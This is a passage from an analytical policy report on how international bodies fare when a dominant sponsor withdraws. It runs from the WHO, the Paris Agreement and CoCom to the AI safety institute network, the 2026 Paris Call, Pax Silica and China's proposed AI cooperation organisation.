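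The WHO's formal mandate did not shrink. In May 2025, four months after the United States gave notice that it would leave, 124 states voted for a new agreement on preparing for pandemics and none voted against. The United States took no part, and members still had to negotiate how to share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them. But support for the WHO's emergency fund fell by more than 30% during 2025, and delegates at the 2026 assembly warned that staff cuts were weakening the WHO's response to crises.

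In CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, from November 2026, Indonesia's health minister calls the American exit "not a total disaster" and points out that the budget is close to its level before COVID-19. He also says that the WHO is not ready for a new global outbreak and isn't doing enough about a severe Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These judgements are compatible, since an organisation can balance its books and still be worse at the work people most need from it. He was running for director-general at the time, so he had reasons both to reassure members and to call for change.

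Meanwhile the United States has been building an alternative to the WHO. Health Policy Watch counts about fifteen bilateral health deals, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion. These deals give the United States some of what it got from the WHO, such as information on outbreaks, without the other members having a say, so it would gain less by rejoining.

### Membership and ambition in the Paris Agreement

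Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country is meant to set its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and submit a new one every five years. The United States, which produced a little over a tenth of the world's emissions, contributed money for poorer countries, a pledge to cut its own emissions and, perhaps most importantly, diplomatic weight. Its joint announcement with China in 2014 had helped make the agreement possible.

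A withdrawal clause protected the Paris Agreement the first time the United States left. Countries could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, one day after he lost the election. The United States rejoined on 19 February 2021. The second time, only the one-year wait applied, so Trump gave notice in January 2025 and the United States left in January 2026.

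No other country left after either withdrawal, and 194 parties remained in early 2026. This is weak evidence of cohesion, because each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so a country that wants to do less can do so without leaving.

Other countries set more ambitious climate targets during the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement than during the second. The European Union, China, Japan and South Korea all announced targets during the first for cutting their net emissions to zero by 2050 or 2060. Only about a dozen countries met the February 2025 deadline for new targets, but the United States had given notice of its second withdrawal barely two weeks earlier, so that can't explain much of the delay. China later offered to cut emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035, which many analysts thought too little.

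The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that full delivery of all national targets would hold warming to 2.3–2.5°C this century, and that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C. That estimate covers only the direct effect of the withdrawal. The indirect effect might be larger if other governments promise less because a big competitor has promised nothing, but nobody can measure what they would have promised otherwise.

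Climate funding fell each time the United States withdrew. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. Michael Bloomberg's foundation and other American donors offered to cover the US share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, though they couldn't commit the country to cutting emissions.

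### CoCom and its weaker successor

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had seventeen members, made up of most NATO countries plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons and advanced goods that they would not sell to communist countries, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

CoCom had no treaty, and much of its force came from American leverage, at first through aid for rebuilding Europe and later through access to American technology and customers. After a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, the US Congress punished them by restricting their access to the American market.

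American leverage over other members had limits. In 1957 Britain relaxed its controls on trade with China over American objections. In 1982 the Reagan administration used sanctions to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the administration lifted the sanctions within months. Members cooperated more reliably when they too saw a military danger than when they mainly saw lost sales.

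CoCom's members lost their shared threat when the Soviet Union collapsed, and they closed the organization in March 1994, before agreeing on a successor. That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States wanted members to consult one another before sensitive sales, but other governments refused. The United States settled for a system in which each member decides for itself and reports some decisions afterwards, so one member may still make a sale that another has refused.

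Wassenaar had 33 founding members, including Russia, and reached 42 when India joined in 2017. That is more than twice as many members as CoCom had, but their obligations are much weaker. CoCom required unanimity to approve an export, so any member could block one. Wassenaar requires consensus to add an item to its control lists, so any member can block a new control. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian objections have held up many proposed additions. The United States and some allies have responded by adopting matching controls outside Wassenaar, including on quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips.

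I doubt a better charter would have saved CoCom, because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict. A different membership rule might have made its successor more useful, but it would also have excluded a major arms exporter.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the sponsor supplied | What changed its interest | Which signs moved | Rule that helped or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Technology, management, 61% of the initial money | Its early aims were met, rivals appeared and the Cold War ended | Membership grew, the mandate for a single system weakened, and members privatised it | A promised renegotiation helped to share control. Consultation did not stop rival systems |
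| UNESCO | 22–25% of the regular budget | Political disputes and an American funding law | Resources fell sharply, a few members left, and output continued | Loss of voting rights did not restore payments |
| WHO | 22% of dues, large voluntary gifts, experts | COVID-19 and changes of government | Resources fell and emergency work weakened, with little change in membership | A year's notice helped in 2020 but not in 2025. The ceiling left out voluntary money |
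| Paris Agreement | Emission cuts, climate finance, diplomatic weight | Changes of government | Membership held, finance fell, and ambition moved both ways | A four-year delay limited the first exit |
| CoCom and Wassenaar | Technology, aid, access to its market | The Soviet Union collapsed | CoCom closed. Its successor had more members and a weaker mandate | Unanimity first restricted exports, then protected them |

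Notice periods worked when they outlasted the government that wanted to leave. A year was long enough in 2020, because an election was due within months, but too short in 2025, when the next one was almost four years away. A coalition could ask for longer notice, but a sponsor that expects to change its mind may refuse to sign, and one that has signed can stop paying during the notice period.

Members and foundations could replace some of the lost money, but nobody could make another country's emission cuts for it or force American companies to obey an export ban. The United States tends to keep funding work that benefits it directly. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes*, found that its support for the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which controls parasitic lampreys that kill valuable fish, stayed about level in 2025 while many other bodies lost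 funding. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's point that parties contribute more when they also benefit individually.

The United States is the sponsor in all of these well-known cases, and one administration decided on the latest withdrawals from UNESCO, the WHO and the Paris Agreement within about six months.

These organizations also faced several pressures at once. Other Western governments were cutting aid when the United States left the WHO. WHO assistant director-general Bruce Aylward estimated that health aid could fall by 55% from its pandemic peak by 2030, according to UA.News' *Do 2030 roku pomoc zdrowotna może spaść o 55% względem szczytu pandemii*. The WHO would therefore have had to make some of its cuts even if the United States had stayed. At Intelsat, the Cold War ended after regional satellites had appeared and while the new cables were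 arriving, so the effect of each can't be observed separately.

How fast the technology changes may matter most for AI. Intelsat's members took almost nine years to replace the interim treaty and another six to finish the change of management. They had time to do this because satellites stayed in use much longer than AI models do. If early decisions matter most in AI, as the United States believed they did for satellites, a promise to share control in nine years might be of very little use to the members who accept it.

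## The AI safety institute network, the summits and the Paris Call

Intelsat's members had almost nine years to arrange a smaller role for the United States, while the Network's members had two months. The Biden administration launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and he took office on 20 January 2025. The Network is therefore the closest thing in AI policy to a before-and-after test of what happens when a sponsor's government changes its mind. The test is imperfect because the founders knew the Biden administration was about to leave and may have asked less of one another for that reason.

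### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced a testing institute that week. Several developers, nearly all American or American-owned, made a voluntary commitment to let governments test their models before release. The coalition arguably had two sponsors at that stage, because Britain convened it and the United States had most of the companies.

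At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network grew out of that statement, with slightly different members. Kenya joined, while Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took no seats separate from the European Union's.

NIST's launch fact sheet lists the members' four priorities as safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. The members also agreed on six qualities a risk assessment should have, including being reproducible and actionable. The United States took the chair while the Network's governance, structure and frequency of meetings were still to be discussed. The announcement set no term for the chair, whereas Intelsat's founders had set a date for their promised renegotiation.

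Some of the aims that observers later attributed to the Trump administration predated it. The Biden administration said it hoped the Network would help avoid a patchwork of global rules that could hamper innovation. On the same day, it set up a purely American taskforce, with members from the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency, to test models for national security risks and help keep the American lead in AI. The change of government altered the balance between these aims and the cooperative ones.

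The first joint test was also modest. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model adds information that is not in the text it was given. None of these is a dangerous capability. The testers mainly learned that small differences in method can change the results, which is useful to know before comparing the findings of ten institutes.

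### What the new American government changed

The first public break came at the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which France and India chaired. According to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, 61 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry.

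Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security, according to a Guardian report quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. This explanation is plausible at face value, though Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public difference with Washington.

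Signing the statement was a poor test of commitment to safety, because a government could have refused either because it cared too little about safety or because it cared more than the drafters did. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) prioritises wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, energy use and international coordination. "Safe" and "secure" appear mostly in lists of adjectives. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft from late January and quoted the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who complained that it ignored the global security risks of superintelligent systems.

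The changes to the institutes are better evidence. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the centre's work on cyber and biological risks but also told it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

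The centre chaired a group meant to build common approaches to safety, but it now had instructions to resist one possible result of those approaches. In terms of the earlier worked example, the sponsor valued the members' research less than before, but still valued it somewhat. American officials still wanted good tests, especially of foreign models. That autumn the centre evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and, in its published report, judged them less capable and less secure than American ones.

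The United States pledged $3.8 million at the launch, to come from USAID within the 2025 fiscal year. The new administration froze most foreign aid on its first day and had closed USAID as an independent agency by July, so probably little of that money reached researchers. The other funders' pledges did not depend on the American money.

The members nevertheless completed their second and third joint tests during 2025. In December they met in San Diego, changed the Network's name and gave Britain the new role of coordinator. UK government officials describe the job as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, which sounds weaker than the American role of chair.

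India held the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The change of theme shows in President Emmanuel Macron's keynote, which began with India's digital infrastructure and a Mumbai street vendor who can now take instant payments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Nearly ninety governments and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the United States, as the dominant sponsor, was willing to sign again once the terms required very little of it. The same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that his government rejected global governance of AI.

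| Step | Membership | Resources | Mandate | Joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2024 | Ten members | Over $11 million in pledges for one research agenda | Safety research, testing and risk assessment | First joint test |
| American and British changes, February to June 2025 | Unchanged | USAID pledge in doubt | Unchanged on paper | Second and third joint tests during the year |
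| San Diego, December 2025 | Unchanged | No new money in the announcement | Narrower, centred on measurement and evaluation | Members record points of agreement and open questions |
| India summit to July 2026 | Unchanged | No common budget | Unchanged | Guide to best practice |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Unchanged, but few members sign the Call | No pledge in the Call | Signers see a role for the Network in making results comparable | None from the Call so far |

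Only the Network's mandate clearly changed, so this is at most a mild case of hollowing. Members kept working together throughout, but nothing they published depended on access that only the United States could grant. The Network has survived its sponsor's loss of interest partly because it was not yet doing the work that most needed a sponsor.

### Why the Network dropped "safety"

The new name looks like a result of American pressure. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, and it hosted the meeting that confirmed the change. The administration also pays attention to names. Trump later signed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, and American officials now write "Super Intelligence", as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. But nobody has published a record of the talks, so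 it isn't clear whether American officials demanded a new name or whether others proposed one to keep the United States in the network. Either would be an effect of the sponsor's leverage, since members can give way because they fear it will leave, even if it never threatens to.

Europeans had also been moving away from the word "safety", some of them before the Americans. France planned the 2025 summit under the title "AI Action" while Joe Biden was still president. The French institute, founded in January 2025, has "evaluation" and "sécurité" in its name, and "sécurité" can mean either safety or security. Britain renamed its institute in February, four months before the United States did. The Network might have ended up with a different name even if the Americans had stayed neutral.

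This explanation fits the members outside Europe poorly, however. Japan's institute still had "safety" in its name in November 2026, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi referred to it in a statement that 春夏冬 reproduced. If people had generally lost faith in the word, the national institutes should have dropped it too. Instead, the countries whose governments had changed their emphasis dropped it at home, and then it disappeared from the Network they had led. Europeans were also ready to use the word again a year later, when Macron named his initiative the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

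According to the members, the work had become more technical. At the launch they said they wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". In December 2025 Adam Beaumont, the British institute's interim director, said the focus would be on "supporting partners to develop rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The same press release quoted the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, on trust as the foundation of progress, and linked public trust to wider adoption of AI. All these statements concern testing, but the later ones leave out what the tests are meant to prevent.

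The technical explanation has some merit. The first joint test, a year before the name change, was already a study of measurement methods, and an engineer at one of the institutes might have noticed little difference after San Diego. But a wish for better measurement does not explain why the members removed "safety" from the name, since a measurement network can keep the word in its title, as the Japanese institute does. Most likely, technical work was what all ten members could still agree on, and the American position, with British help, determined what they could call it. Minutes of the San Diego talks would be the best evidence for or against this account. A return to the old name under a different American government would also support it.

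### The safety report and the United Nations panel

Two other projects show what happens when the sponsor withholds only its political support. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British institute runs its secretariat. Thirty countries, including the United States, backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. About thirty countries and organisations backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the United States had declined.

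The report still came out without US endorsement, and more than a hundred experts contributed to it. The project kept its money and technical inputs because the United States had not paid for the secretariat and could not take away the published research that the writers mainly used. It lost some political cover, which may matter in Washington, where readers can now disregard a report their own government has not endorsed.

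In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

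Almost no government joined the United States in voting against the scientific panel. This is weaker evidence of limited American leverage than the margin suggests, because the panel reviews evidence and cannot bind anyone, so supporting it committed governments to little, and Washington made no serious threat against those that did. The vote does show that the Network's other nine members weren't simply waiting for American permission. Neither the panel nor the report can test a model before its developer releases it.

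### Who signed the Paris Call

By mid-2026, pressure for something stronger was growing. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, Macron asked wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said an "international forum" was needed, according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). On 9 November, Macron held a follow-up meeting of about fifty people, at the Élysée Palace and by video, which ended with the Paris Call.

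Within a day, two of the signing governments had published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and omits one company, Sakana AI of Tokyo.

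The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong to include Japan as a signer. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, told reporters on 10 November that his government had stayed out of the document because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach yet. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reporting the Élysée's communiqué, names the governments that took part in the meeting. Apart from the United States, they are the same nine as on the Dutch list, so someone in The Hague probably mistook participants for signers. The British and Sierra Leonean signatures are therefore in doubt as well. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the endorsers, perhaps from a similar list.

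The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference may be left over from a draft, though verification is the item on which governments tend to disagree most. The Call stayed open to new endorsements, but none had clearly been added by early December.

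Not everyone in the meeting signed, although Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone" (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States is on neither list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that China, Google and Meta are also missing. On Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used a little under half of the chips used by the five biggest American developers. The other three, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, did not sign.

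### What the signers promised

The Call goes further than the Network's current mandate. It lists loss of control and growing model autonomy as risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to build a shared public repository for them.

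The promises are weaker where they would require developers to grant access. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now turns some evaluators away could continue to do so without breaking its promise. The signers agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for handling incidents would help.

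Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc reports that the signers set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* expresses doubt about how much the Call can achieve without the United States and China.

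These objections are fair, but a voluntary text can still be useful if it gives others something to check. A standard format for results would make it easier to see which developers had published nothing. The French presidency's claim that the Call was the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response should be treated with more caution, because sixteen companies had already made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, which the Call itself cites. It is newer for companies and governments to sign the same document.

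### Organising without Washington

The Call is some evidence that members can organise without the sponsor. France convened the meeting, and six states signed a text that the American government had not signed, knowing that the largest players might not join. In the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, groups usually abandoned a joint body when even one or two players refused to join. The Paris signers may have been more willing to go ahead because they risked so little. They set up no fund or secretariat, and there is no penalty for inaction.

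They also bypassed the American government by signing up American companies directly. This suits the companies to some extent. Governments promised them clearer liability rules and "legal certainty for their economic development", and a common testing framework could spare developers a different set of tests in each country. The companies therefore get a private benefit from a public good, a pattern Olson and Zeckhauser would recognise. But a company can leave as easily as it joined, and it will have reason to if competitors such as Google or Meta gain by staying out.

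Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, are on the Call's shorter list of signers, so the Call is not really the Network under new leadership. Finland and the Netherlands also signed, and they belong to the European Union, a third Network member. The signers want the Network to make evaluation methods and results more comparable between countries, so they depend on a group that still includes the United States and whose members mostly have not endorsed their plan. If the American institute objected to a common framework, the signers could build one elsewhere, but they would lose the help of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean evaluators unless those institutes chose to work with both groups.

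Several of those members seem to value staying close to Washington more. Six days after the Paris meeting, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States and four other countries in a declaration on AI supply chains, The Tribune reports. None of the six Paris signers was among the ten. A government can support both kinds of agreement, and Japan's reasons for not signing in Paris were about method. Still, one would expect this pattern if American leverage now comes more from technology and supply than from safety institutes.

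The signers still need American cooperation to keep their hardest promises. Developers agreed to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Other governments can impose standards on models sold in their own markets, but OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly in the United States, and only American authorities could reliably inspect a training run there or order it to stop. The signers also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models. France still lacked much of the most advanced AI, and Macron had asked the United States in June to share it.

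### France, Britain and Japan as alternative hosts

Several members would like to convene the meetings. Japan and France agreed in April 2026 to work more closely on the safety and security risks of AI models, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) records that Macron supported Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit. At the Paris meeting in November, Takaichi said she wanted to hold the summit soon and would encourage other governments to make better use of the Hiroshima process, a set of G7 principles and reporting practices that Japan started in 2023. Japan therefore had its own framework to promote when it declined to sign the French one.

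Britain has made the largest offer so far. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the Paris call and, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation. Three weeks later he said he would share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries. He also wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Under the proposed guardrails, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risks.

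The offer of expertise is the more practical of the two, because skilled evaluators are one of the technical inputs that countries other than the United States can supply. It would also make other members dependent on Britain, which could be an improvement if they then had two possible partners instead of one. But the United States has leverage over Britain too. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was pursuing an AI defence partnership with the United States while also seeking global rules that Trump rejects. If he had to choose, he seems unlikely to give up the partnership.

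A single country could again veto the Manchester plan. A Politico analysis from December 2026, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, says Burnham will need the approval of both the United States and China, and that the American government resists international regulation. He was likely to avoid any big move when he took over the G20 from Trump in Miami that month, and to begin private talks towards a deal at the Manchester summit the following November. One person familiar with the discussions described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing". The G20 works by consensus, so a willing group might have to act outside it. This would avoid an American veto but would not give the group authority over the companies in California.

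## Coalitions built on access to the sponsor's technology

Days after the Paris meeting, Britain, Japan and three other Network members signed the supply-chain declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition. The coalition's appeal is access to American chips and AI models, a club good that can be withheld from non-members.

### Who belongs and what they promised

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. It mainly aims to secure supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and the security of AI itself is only one strand. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven founders: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax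 Silica*.

The State Department seems to have picked Pax Silica's members for what they could supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) notes that Japan and South Korea know how to manufacture chips, Australia has minerals, Qatar and the Emirates have energy and capital, and Sweden makes 5G equipment. Ten more parties, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined around a summit in June 2026. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

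Members promised little in the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and will act against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduced a version in December that includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for American leadership. A copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks that paragraph. The State Department may have dropped it to make signing easier for later members, but there could be a more ordinary explanation.

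The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific about what members should protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the State Department's text. Its first category is sensitive technology that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signers call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and plan working groups, with five proposed so far:

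- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The text sets no deadlines or penalties. Only the fifth group deals directly with AI security, and given the focus of the other groups, it may spend more time on stolen technology and attacks on data centres than on models that behave dangerously.

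The ten signers were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the next week, A News reported. By early December, there was no public confirmation that any of them had signed. All four already belong to Pax Silica, so the doubt is only about the newer text. The delay may be procedural, since the EU's member states had to give their preliminary consent before the EU joined the coalition in June.

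### What members gain and what they can lose

Members of Pax Silica get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, the Atlantic Council reports. They may also get funding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a State Department plan for three funding agreements of $1 million to $50 million each. The first project is a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports. In a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap.

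The most important benefit is probably continued access to American models and chips, which neither declaration guarantees. Many signatories wanted reassurance in the summer of 2026, after the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. A coalition member can lose access because of a decision unrelated to its own conduct. Nobody suggests, for example, that the hold was a punishment for Pax Silica's members.

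American rules on chip exports have treated partners unevenly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. India, Singapore and the Emirates, all in the second tier, objected to staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme, and all three countries later joined Pax Silica. They may now get better chips than the tiers would have allowed. However, negotiated access is less predictable than a published tier, because the sponsor can reopen the arrangement whenever it wants something else.

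The programme for exporting American AI is also less open to partner countries than they might have hoped. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in February 2026 that it would bring those countries' companies into the American system. The guidance issued in March did not mention this, and foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the export consortia.

Five days after the San Francisco signing, Trump told reporters that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. It's far from clear that this will become policy, because it would undercut his export programme. If it did, it would hurt the Gulf members in particular, since energy and capital for data centres are what they have to offer.

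### The paused technology deal with Britain

Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025. Four days later, British officials confirmed that the United States had stopped implementing the Technology Prosperity Deal, a separate $40 billion agreement with Britain, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The two governments had agreed the deal, which covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September.

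Official sources document the pause more clearly than the reasons for it. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes Kratsios as hoping to resume work "in line with Section III" of the deal. According to TechInformed, the agreement is not binding, either side can discontinue it, and it takes effect only alongside substantive progress on the two countries' wider trade deal. Britain had therefore accepted the link between technology and trade before the United States used it.

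British officials said the pause followed American demands for concessions on trade issues outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The disputes were over food standards, industrial rules, digital regulation and Britain's 2% tax on the revenues of large internet companies. The US trade representative had called the tax discriminatory in May, but Britain had just confirmed that it would keep it. The tax raises about £800 million a year. One official called the American move "hardball negotiating", according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.

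None of these disputes was about the safety of AI models. A sponsor can evidently use access to its technology to press for concessions in unrelated fields, and a charter that covers only safety would not prevent this.

The threat may have been weaker than the $40 billion figure suggests. Andrew Dowler of Blackstone, an investment firm that announced a commitment during the state visit, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the link between the deal and such investments was "correlation, not causation". If other investors took the same view, much of the money would have come without the deal.

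In February 2026 a minister said the government was still holding regular discussions on resuming work (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). In May an MP asked what progress ministers had made in setting up the deal's working group (UK Parliament, 2026). It is unclear whether the deal ever fully resumed. Britain still stayed in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration eleven months after the pause. Leaving Pax Silica would have closed one route to American technology without reopening the other, the paused deal.

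### Talks between the sponsor and its rival

The San Francisco signers agreed to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors just before their sponsor met with China. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the new declaration, said China opposed closed, exclusive groups in AI.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump ruled out closer technical cooperation at the time because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead, saying "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and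 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments aimed to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems (VOA 2026, citing Reuters). In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious incidents, but it was not yet working.

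The Shenzhen meeting produced few public results. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi also called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but it is a short summary on a financial news site, and no text of any guardrails seems to have been published. The leaders apparently agreed on a direction but had no working warning system or common test to announce.

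Pax Silica's other members did not take part in these talks. They might still benefit, because a warning that prevents a crisis between the United States and China is a public good. Shared testing methods are more awkward, because comparing such methods is the Network's main work and China is not in the Network. If the two countries with most of the notable models agreed on a method, the other institutes would have a strong reason to adopt it, whatever they thought of it. This would be an example of Gruber's go-it-alone power.

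Members also run the commercial risk that the United States could relax export controls that it wants them to keep. Neither Pax Silica declaration gives them a veto like CoCom's if that happens. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two leaders met. The next day, however, Trump left open the possibility of selling older chips to China.

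### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own coalition in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues report that Shanghai is also its tentative headquarters. No budget seems to be public, so it's unclear how much of the funding China will provide.

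The participants in their discussion were unimpressed, noting that few governments had sent senior signatories, that no Western countries and few African ones took part, and that the organisation had offered no clear commitments. But they spoke within days of the signing, and Pax Silica was also little more than a short statement of aims when it was equally new.

China presents its organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. The participants thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. A published model is close to a public good, and a government that has downloaded one can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. China therefore has less leverage over these countries than the United States has over customers for its closed models, and the countries have less reason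 to join a coalition. This could change, because Chinese companies have begun to stage their releases for commercial reasons.

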